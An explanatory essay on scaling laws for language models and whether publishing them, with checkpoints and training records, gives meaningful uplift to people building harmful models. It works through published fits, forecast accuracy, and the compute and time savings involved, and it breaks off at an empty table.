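# Does Publishing Scaling Laws and Open Training Results Help People Build More Harmful AI Models?

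## Scaling laws, released models and the worry about publishing them

A scaling law is a formula that predicts an AI model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many small models, recording how well each performs and fitting a curve to the results. They can then use the curve to estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. This is useful because developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Universities, non-profit institutes and some companies publish their scaling laws, often with the small models and the code and records behind them.

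Some of the same researchers have warned that this material could help people with bad intentions build more harmful models. The warning and the terms that follow mainly concern language models.

### How a scaling law works

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. A model with loss L is about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next token from e^L equally likely candidates.

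Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple approximation holds for standard language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the program calculates how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

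Loss usually falls with compute along a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, use this form:

L = E + λ × C^(−η)

No model can get below E, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant λ sets the height of the curve above E, and η sets how steeply it drops. Constants like these, estimated from a particular set of training runs, are called the "fit".

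For models trained on RedPajama, a public collection of text, Gadre and colleagues estimated E at 1.84 and η at 0.136. At 20 tokens per parameter, their remaining constants give a λ of about 563. The 1-billion-parameter model should then reach a loss of about 2.89. Making both the model and its data ten times larger raises compute a hundredfold, to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and lowers the predicted loss to about 2.40. This is like choosing the next token from about 11 equally likely candidates instead of about 18. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss only to about 2.14.

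The same amount of training compute can produce a large model trained on little data or a smaller model trained on more. The ratio of training tokens to parameters is called the token multiplier, and the compute-optimal ratio is the one that gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, which researchers call over-training, because the finished model takes less compute to run. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, for example, was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter.

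The modern literature dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to language models across a grid of model and dataset sizes. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow roughly in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and used a similar amount of compute. Other groups adopted the ratio as a rule of thumb, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) recount in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that many institutions began building large models partly because scaling laws made the results predictable.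 This is an observation about motives, not a measurement, but it suggests that scaling laws have influenced what well-funded organisations do.

### What a scaling study releases

Authors of a scaling study may publish up to four kinds of material: the fit, the training records, the code and the checkpoints.

The fit is a handful of numbers that fills one line of a table. Training records are the configurations, loss curves and evaluation results of the runs, including failed ones. Gadre and colleagues, for instance, trained 435 small models while searching for good settings, set aside the ones that performed poorly, and published the full list of configurations. The code trains the models and fits the curve. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during or at the end of training, and anyone who downloads one can run it or train it further.

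Some groups publish all four. Kricheli and colleagues released about 1,900 trained models with their training metrics and code, though the largest has only 77 million parameters. The main collection from Gadre and colleagues has 104 models, the largest of which have 6.9 billion parameters.

These checkpoints are base models, trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions or refuse requests. Much of the debate about released models concerns how easily a malicious user can remove safeguards, but a base model has no refusal training to remove. Gadre and colleagues warned on release that their models were "not aligned with post-training".

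Publishing a scaling study also differs from the better-known practice of releasing open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies releasing open weights usually withhold the training code and data. Users therefore get a capable model but little help in making another. A scaling study typically gives readers weak models and a detailed account of how to make them.

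That account is harder to keep secret than a model. RAND, a US research organisation, has studied how AI developers might protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which it calls algorithmic insights. A developer can keep a model's weights in one secured place, but these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Withholding a scaling paper may therefore be less effective at preventing spread than withholding a checkpoint.

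### What "more harmful" can mean

Gadre and colleagues state the worry most clearly themselves. In a short passage on broader impact, they wrote that "nefarious actors may use scaling laws to help design more harmful models". They also acknowledged that people could misuse the models they released. The claim about scaling laws is the less familiar of the two, and it concerns models that nobody has built yet rather than existing checkpoints.

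Gadre and colleagues raise this concern as a possibility but don't specify who the actors are, what harm they would do or how much a scaling law would contribute. Kricheli and colleagues mention the same concern in milder terms, referring to "any marginal acceleration" from more accurate scaling laws.

"More harmful" is ambiguous. A scaling law could help someone train a more capable general model, which they or someone else then misuses. General ability carries over to harmful uses, since a system that writes working code can also help write malware. A company that intends no harm could follow a published law to build a better coding assistant, which criminals could later use to prepare attacks.

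A scaling law could also help someone build a model for a harmful task from the start, with training data and tests chosen for that task. Malicious actors can also start with an existing open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which investigators fine-tuned open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the added risk.

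An ordinary scaling law predicts loss on general text, so it is directly relevant to building a more capable general model. Someone building a model for a harmful task would need a law fitted to that task, or would have to assume that lower loss on general text brings better performance on it. Gadre and colleagues contrast the misuse they fear with their own interest in "popular evaluation settings", so they may have had purpose-built models in mind, but their wording also fits more capable general models.

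### Who might use the material

Budget and skill decide what a reader can do with a scaling law. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how attackers might steal models, considers a range from opportunistic criminals, often after money, to highly resourced states. For the question of who could train a model, it helps to separate four kinds of actor:

- An individual relies on personal funds and on whatever skill that one person has, from almost none to expert.
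- A criminal group can rent chips and hire a few specialists, and generally wants a return on the money.
- A company or mid-sized laboratory employs engineers who can train models from scratch. Its aims are usually lawful, but it may produce the general model that others misuse.
- A state can match the spending of the largest developers and can call on experts whose work never becomes public.

Gadre and colleagues used about 1,000 chip-hours on A100s, a type of data-centre processor, for 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP of training. At that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model in the numerical example would take about 450 chip-hours, which a determined individual could rent. The 10-billion-parameter model would take about 45,000 chip-hours, or some sixty chips running for a month. That would be an ordinary project for a company but a serious investment for a criminal group. Few actors besides states and the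 largest developers could pay for a leading system.

These limits apply much less to using a model than to training one. Tse and colleagues, who instead group actors by their ability to modify open-weight models, stress that ability passes from one group to another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download and run. By contrast, a person who cannot train a model gains nothing directly from a fitted value such as η = 0.136, and benefits only if someone else uses it to build a model and shares that model.

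### Uplift, and the steps between a publication and a harm

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a publication than without it. Suppose a laboratory would need ten months to train a model without a new paper and nine months with it. The uplift is one month, even if the engineers consulted the paper every day.

The term "uplift" is common in research on the dangers of AI models themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an uplift study as a controlled trial that compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. It also quotes a developer's safety threshold that counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies a similar test to society as a whole. It uses the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models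 and other technologies already pose.

Any estimate of how much a scaling paper helps people build harmful models depends on the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline, which suits a study of what AI adds to cybercrime. That would be the wrong baseline for a scaling paper, because someone who never sees the paper still has earlier papers and existing models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable systems, depending on the ability.

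For a publication to cause harm by helping someone build a model, all of the following must hold:

1. Someone who intends harm, or whose model others will misuse, reads the material and understands it.
2. That actor trains or adapts a model instead of using one that already exists.
3. The actor has the chips, data and skill to do it.
4. The publication makes the model better, cheaper or earlier than it would otherwise have been.
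5. The improvement matters for a harmful task, and other available models would not have served as well.
6. Someone uses the model in an attempt to do harm, and the attempt succeeds where it would otherwise have failed or never taken place.

One unlikely condition can make the whole path unlikely. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the path from one reader to one harm would have a probability of 1 in 64. A low probability per reader doesn't mean the total risk is low, because a paper may have many readers and some harms are very large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* combines the number of actors, how often they make attempts, their chance of success and the resulting harm. A publication could raise several of these at once, for example if cheaper training attracted more actors and gave each a better model.

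Whether a publication leads to harm also depends on factors outside it. NIST, the US standards agency, stresses in draft guidelines that misuse risk results partly from the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors and from society's defences. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), a theoretical study of whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, also gives weight to independent discovery. If other researchers would soon have found the same result, publishing it mainly makes it available sooner.

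The main obstacle to building a harmful model is also likely to differ between actors. Individuals will often lack the chips to train a dangerous model. A state has the chips, but it can also run small experiments and fit its own scaling law, so it probably has less to gain from reading a published one.

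## What a reader can do with a published scaling law

Anyone planning to train a model with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how large to make it and how much text to train it on. A published scaling law lets a reader estimate both before training, though its forecasts are much more reliable for some purposes than for others.

### Choosing a size and an amount of data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this law to the results:

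L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss no model can get below. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by about 18%.

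Since C = 6ND, a reader with a fixed amount of compute who chooses a larger model has to train it on less data: D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N makes the middle term smaller and the last term bigger. Loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which calculus places at:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from seeing less data. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split:

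N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. More generally, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in compute, so a fixed rule such as 20 tokens per parameter works reasonably well over a few orders of magnitude.

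A reader doesn't need to do the algebra, because Hoffmann and colleagues also published a table of model sizes with the training tokens and compute for each. For a 1-trillion-parameter model, it lists 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are approximate. The researchers estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways, and they put the best model size for Gopher's training compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

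The law also leaves out much of the plan, including the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the batch size (how much text the model processes in each step) and the number of layers. Hoffmann and colleagues took these settings from earlier work and their own rules of thumb, and a reader would also have to find them elsewhere.

### Paying more for training to get a smaller model

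*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Someone who plans to over-train a smaller model needs to know how much performance they would give up.

Gadre and colleagues rewrote the Hoffmann law to answer this. They assumed that α and β are equal, set η = α/2, and replaced N and D with training compute C and the token multiplier M = D/N. Since N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6), the law becomes:

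L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The constants a and b are A and B, each multiplied by 6^η. As M rises, the model has fewer parameters for its compute, so the term with a grows, and it sees more data, so the term with b shrinks. M changes the height of the loss curve but not the exponent η, so a given degree of over-training raises the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion at every scale.

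Most people judge a model by its answers to test questions, not by its loss. Gadre and colleagues therefore fitted a second law, from loss to the average share of wrong answers on 17 benchmarks:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as loss improves. A reader can put C and M into the first law and the resulting loss into the second. For models trained on RedPajama, the published numbers are:

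L = 1.84 + (212 × M^0.136 + 367 × M^(−0.136)) × C^(−0.136)

Err = 0.857 − 2.21 × e^(−0.715L)

Suppose a reader is considering a model with 6.9 billion parameters and M = 20, which needs 138 billion tokens and 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The bracket in the first law is the λ of about 563 from the earlier example, and C^(−0.136) is about 0.0011. Multiplying them gives a reducible loss of 0.62, for a total loss of 2.46. The second law then gives an average error of 48%. The same steps for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and M = 640 give a loss of 2.54 and an error of 50%.

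| | Larger model | Smaller, over-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Token multiplier | 20 | 640 |
| Training tokens | 138 billion | 896 billion |
| Training compute | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Predicted loss | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| Predicted average error | 48% | 50% |
| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 13.8 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Operations per token when running | about 14 billion | about 3 billion |

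The smaller model takes about a third more compute to train and is slightly worse, but it is about a fifth of the size, which makes it easier to store and run. According to the law, a model with about 4.3 billion parameters trained at M = 20 would reach the same loss of 2.54 with 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The over-trained model needs more than three times that training compute to reach the same loss with about a third of the parameters.

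A misuser would rarely run the smaller model enough to make up for this extra compute. It saves about 6 billion operations per token compared with the 4.3-billion-parameter model, so it would have to process roughly 900 billion tokens to break even. A fraudster who generated a million messages of 500 tokens each would use half a billion tokens.

A smaller model is more likely to appeal because it needs less hardware. If it fits on a machine the user already owns, the user doesn't have to rent chips, and no company can see or refuse the requests. This matters little at the sizes in the example, since many home computers could run either model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a fivefold reduction in size would cut the memory needed from about 140 GB to 28 GB, so it could run on roughly one high-end graphics card instead of several data-centre chips. If someone else trains and releases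 such a model, its users get the benefit of over-training without paying for it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Gadre and colleagues checked their laws by training the models they had made predictions about. They trained 104 models in total on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), with token multipliers (M) from about 5 to 640. For each collection, they fitted the loss law to five small runs. Four were models of 11 to 411 million parameters at M = 20, and the fifth was an 11-million-parameter model at M = 320. The five runs together took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 100 A100 chip-hours.

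The researchers actually trained both models in the worked example. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which took about 300 times more compute than the five small runs, the predicted loss was within 0.7% of the measured loss. The prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was equally close. These predictions are accurate enough to show which of the two plans gives the lower loss, because the predicted losses differ by about 3%.

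A 0.7% error in total loss is as large as the effect of using about 20% more or less compute. The error looks small as a percentage because most of the total loss is the 1.84 that no model can remove.

Benchmark results were harder to predict. The researchers had to add a 1.4-billion-parameter run at M = 20 to the fit, which raised the compute it required to about a twentieth of that for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then predicted that model's average error to within 0.05% of its true value. Without the added run, the prediction was off by 10.64%, so the near-perfect result was probably partly luck. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model at M = 640, the prediction was off by 3.6%, or nearly 2 percentage points. That is almost the whole predicted difference between the two plans, so a reader could not safely use the second law to choose between them.

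The laws were still useful for ranking models. Among the nine largest in the collection, the predicted order by average error closely matched the actual order, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match).

### Why an average says little about one harmful skill

Someone who wants a model for a particular harmful task cares about its performance on that task, not its average across 17 benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues also tried to predict how their 6.9-billion-parameter models would do on individual tests, but these predictions were much less accurate than those for the average. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

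| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA (elementary science questions) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tests | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

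The HellaSwag forecast for the model trained on C4 was off by 79.58%. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, a miss of that size means a forecast of about 8% or 72%, either of which would be useless for planning.

The individual forecasts were also unstable. When the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter run out of the fit, the prediction error on HellaSwag for RefinedWeb fell from 81.96% to 6.52%, while the error on OpenBook QA for C4 rose from 16.80% to 96.16%. A reader who has only the fit cannot know in advance which tests it will predict accurately.

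Skills don't all improve the same way as loss falls. In the released results, errors on ARC-Easy fall smoothly, errors on a test of simple computer-science algorithms drop in steps, and errors on a mathematics test stay near the level of random guessing. Averaging over many tests smooths out these differences, but a forecast for a single skill has to account for them.

The choice of benchmarks makes the average even less informative about dangerous abilities. Gadre and colleagues kept only tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance, which excluded tests of any skill that very small models lack completely. Planning an attack and writing working malware are probably such skills, and the published law contains no information about when they would appear.

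Even loss can be hard to predict on an unfamiliar kind of text. For models trained on C4, a dataset filtered for English, predictions of loss on computer code were often far off for the larger runs. On German text, which the filter should also have removed, every prediction was within 7.6%. The researchers could not explain in general when a scaling law holds for new kinds of text. Someone building a model to write malicious code therefore could not assume that a law fitted on web text would hold for code.

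### Different data and methods give different fits

A published fit applies to the data and training method used to produce it. The fitted value of E is 1.51 for C4, 1.73 for RefinedWeb and 1.84 for RedPajama. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model at M = 20, the three fits predict losses of about 2.29, 2.42 and 2.46 on the same test text. Changing the data therefore changes the predicted loss twice as much as switching between the two plans in the worked example.

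These losses are also a poor guide to which data is best. C4 gives the lowest loss, partly because the test text comes from C4. But the second law predicts an average error of about 48% for C4 and 46% for RefinedWeb.

Changes in the training method can matter more than changes in the data. The 2020 OpenAI study found that developers with ten times more compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and tokens by the same factor. They attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate falls during training. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for all its models, while Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. A reader who followed the earlier law would have built a model much too large for its data.

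The best split of compute between model size and data also depends on the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time. The exponents are similar, but the best split uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and a correspondingly smaller model.

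Predictions also become less reliable the further a reader extends them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Hoffmann law to runs that used less compute and tests it on runs that used more. It concludes that the law is "not a great predictive model" and that its errors grow as the gap in compute widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen in their own data that the best model size grew a little more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict, and they noted that they might be overestimating the best size for very large compute budgets.

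Gadre and colleagues achieved their 0.7% error across a 300-fold gap in compute, after careful tuning and with the same data and code throughout. A reader who applies their numbers to different data, different code or a much larger run can't count on the same accuracy. It is safer to use the published formula but refit its constants on a few small runs with the reader's own setup.

### Laws fitted at a single token multiplier

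Many research groups train all their small models on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. This saves money, but Kricheli and colleagues prove that using a single ratio leaves part of the law almost undetermined.

Suppose someone replaced the RedPajama fit's constants, a = 212 and b = 367, with a = 100 and b = 620. At M = 20 the bracket comes to 563 in both cases, so the two versions predict the same loss for every amount of compute, and no number of runs at M = 20 could show which was right. At M = 640, the original constants predict a loss of 2.54 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, while the alternative ones predict 2.37, which would make it better than the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The compute-optimal ratio is about 7 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 800 with the alternative ones.

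The reason is simple algebra. If every run has D = kN, the Hoffmann law becomes:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × k^(−β) × N^(−β)

When α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B × k^(−α)) × N^(−α). The data then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. In real fits the exponents are close but not identical, so the data contain a little information about each one's share of the sum.

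Kricheli and colleagues use the condition number to measure how poorly such runs determine A and B separately. Its square root is how many times larger the uncertainty is in the worst-determined combination of A and B than in the best-determined one. They prove that for runs at a single ratio, the condition number grows in proportion to 1/(α−β)² as the exponents approach each other, so halving the gap makes it four times larger. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 and the model sizes in their experiments, it was between 1,000 and 10,000, so the split between A and B was roughly 30 to 100 times more uncertain than their combined effect. Repeating every run would reduce both uncertainties but leave this imbalance unchanged. Training at two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400, largely removes it.

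A reader who plans to train a larger model at the study's ratio of training data to model size needs only the combined effect of the two, which the fit determines well. A reader who wants a small, heavily over-trained model, which is cheap and easy to run, also needs to know how much of that effect comes from each, and this is the part of the law that such studies determine least well.

Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published studies against a condition number limit of 100, and 13 failed, three of them because they had used a single ratio. The study by Gadre and colleagues passed narrowly at 94, but failed at 108 when its five fitting runs were weighted properly, because four of them were at M = 20. Yet its forecast at M = 640 was within 0.7%. If a study fails the test, its prediction at a new ratio is uncertain but not necessarily wrong. The original Hoffmann study passes comfortably,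 but a later refit of its data moved β from 0.285 to 0.366, so passing does not guarantee correct constants either.

The problem's practical importance is less clear than its mathematics. In experiments by Kricheli and colleagues, laws fitted to a full grid of model and data sizes predicted new runs better than laws fitted along fixed ratios of data to model size in 97.3% of comparisons. But those models were very small, and most runs used between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20. When they repeated the comparison on 984 fully trained runs released by other groups, some with more than 10 billion parameters, the more varied designs predicted better only 47% of the time. Within a given set of models and data, a wider spread of ratios was associated with better predictions, but the effect was too uncertain to establish for models of about a billion parameters or more.

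## How much compute and time published results save

Published results can help a developer plan better and so waste less compute. They can also save time, because someone else has already run the experiments. The size of the saving depends on the developer's budget and on how much compute and time it would take to redo the work.

### The gain from a better rule

Researchers express compute savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improved method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^21, the gain is 4.

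Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain from a new method as a function f(C) of training compute C, because it can differ between small and large training runs. A developer who uses the new method with C/f(C) of compute gets the same performance as one who uses the old method with C.

They applied this to the switch from the Kaplan rule of 2020, which put most additional compute into larger models, to the Hoffmann rule of 2022, often called the Chinchilla rule. They assumed that the Hoffmann law gives the true loss of any model, and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule, which they reconstructed as:

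N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. With that much compute, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion training tokens, while the Hoffmann law puts the best split at about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A developer who used the Hoffmann split could match the Kaplan model's loss with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

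Their formula gives very different gains for other budgets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters / tokens | Hoffmann law: parameters / tokens | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion / 6 billion | 0.23 billion / 7 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion / 12 billion | 0.6 billion / 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion / 22 billion | 1.8 billion / 91 billion | 1.8 |
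| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion / 43 billion | 5.8 billion / 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion / 75 billion | 15 billion / 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |
| 5 × 10^23 | 720 billion / 115 billion | 30 billion / 2.8 trillion | 13 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend almost the same model, so knowing the better one saves almost nothing. The recommendations differ more as the budget grows. The Hoffmann column is approximate because the rounded constants in the published law give more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

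The figure of 3.7 compares one published scaling law with another, so it doesn't measure what a developer gains from having a law instead of none. Anyone who followed the published Kaplan rule with a large budget between 2020 and 2022 wasted compute by doing so. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many developers used in that period.

### Checking the size of the gain with two real models

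DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla allow a rough check. Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens come to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens come to 5.9 × 10^23. The Hoffmann law, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, predicts these losses:

Gopher: 1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10^11)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

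Chinchilla: 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of Gopher's reducible loss of 0.303 comes from a shortage of data. To find the gain, we need the smallest amount of compute that reaches the same 0.303 with a better split. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 35.2 billion parameters and 704 billion tokens gets there:

406.4/(3.52 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(7.04 × 10^11)^0.28 = 0.105 + 0.198 = 0.303

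Training that model takes 6 × 3.52 × 10^10 × 7.04 × 10^11 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 3.4 times less than Gopher used. If the developer can choose any ratio of tokens to parameters, the compute needed under the law is lowest at about 16 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Training then takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.9 times less than Gopher used.

Both results are close to 3.7, but this is partly a coincidence, because the 3.7 applies to a budget about 40 times smaller than Gopher's. At Gopher's budget, the reconstructed Kaplan rule would have led to a model with about 720 billion parameters, and correcting it would have given a 13-fold gain. DeepMind built a much smaller model, so it wasted less compute. Three to four times is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the Hoffmann result was worth to one large developer, though it still depends on the Hoffmann law being right.

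### Why large developers gain more from some methods

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, measured at the 2023 budget. The switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, accounts for a factor of 352. The change of scaling rule accounts for a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they count account for a combined factor of only 2.6.

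The first two gains grow with compute, so small developers got much less from them. At 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has mainly benefited developers with large budgets.

The total is very uncertain, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and they extended the measured trends to budgets many thousands of times larger. When they raised or lowered the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* criticises an earlier version of the paper for this kind of extrapolation. That version gave a total of about 21,400 for a longer period and a larger budget, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*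 (2026) repeats that figure. The estimate of 3.7 doesn't depend on the LSTM experiments, because it comes from the Hoffmann law.

### Hyperparameters, code and working time

A developer also needs code that trains the model without errors and the hyperparameters that a scaling law doesn't specify, such as the learning rate and batch size.

One analyst studied nine models similar to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. The analyst's best guess is that publishing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate it, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%. That saving was worth about $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

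These numbers are one analyst's judgements, not measurements. The analyst first guessed that the search for good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's compute. A researcher at an industry laboratory put it at perhaps 10%. The analyst gave the researcher's estimate three times as much weight as their own, which produced 16%, and then halved that to 8% because a developer could have borrowed hyperparameters from other published models.

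An 8% saving equals a gain by a factor of about 1.09, and the top of the interval equals a factor of 1.25. For a large model, copying hyperparameters therefore saves much less compute than correcting a badly wrong scaling rule, but for a small model the two savings may be similar.

The analyst also estimated the effect on working time for two groups that tried to build models like GPT-3. EleutherAI, a research group of mostly part-time contributors, produced GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta produced OPT-175B.

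| Material | Project | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to process it, if available | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

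The analyst estimates that open code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks, and attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. Another explanation is that EleutherAI's project was longer. Its developers worked on the code for about 14 months, while Meta's project log covers about 11 weeks. The savings would have been about 14% of that time for EleutherAI and 18% for Meta.

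The analyst was 90% confident that the later release of open training code would speed up new models from the leading developers, which already had their own code, by no more than a month. Code that contained an important new method could have had a larger effect.

### What it costs to redo a scaling study

A published scaling law saves a capable developer at most what it would cost to produce another one. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the 100 chip-hours Gadre and colleagues used for their loss law cost $200, and the 1,000 they used for their benchmark law cost $2,000.

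Those figures leave out most of the work. Gadre and colleagues don't give a total for their search through 435 small models, but the times they list for models of similar size suggest it took a few thousand chip-hours. They also ran smaller searches with models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. One full run at the larger size took 17,000 chip-hours, so even a few trials at that size could have used far more chip-hours than the rest of the search.

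The large runs that tested the predictions took even more compute. Three models with 6.9 billion parameters took about 51,000 chip-hours. The three most heavily over-trained models with 1.4 billion parameters would have taken about 36,000 more if training time rose in proportion to the number of tokens.

Other studies used widely varying amounts of compute. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* estimates about 3,000 chip-hours for a project with more than 450 runs. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) gives about 4,900 chip-hours for its main law, excluding various additional experiments. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of hyperparameters by Li and colleagues that used nearly one million chip-hours on H800s, a newer type of processor.

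| Work | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
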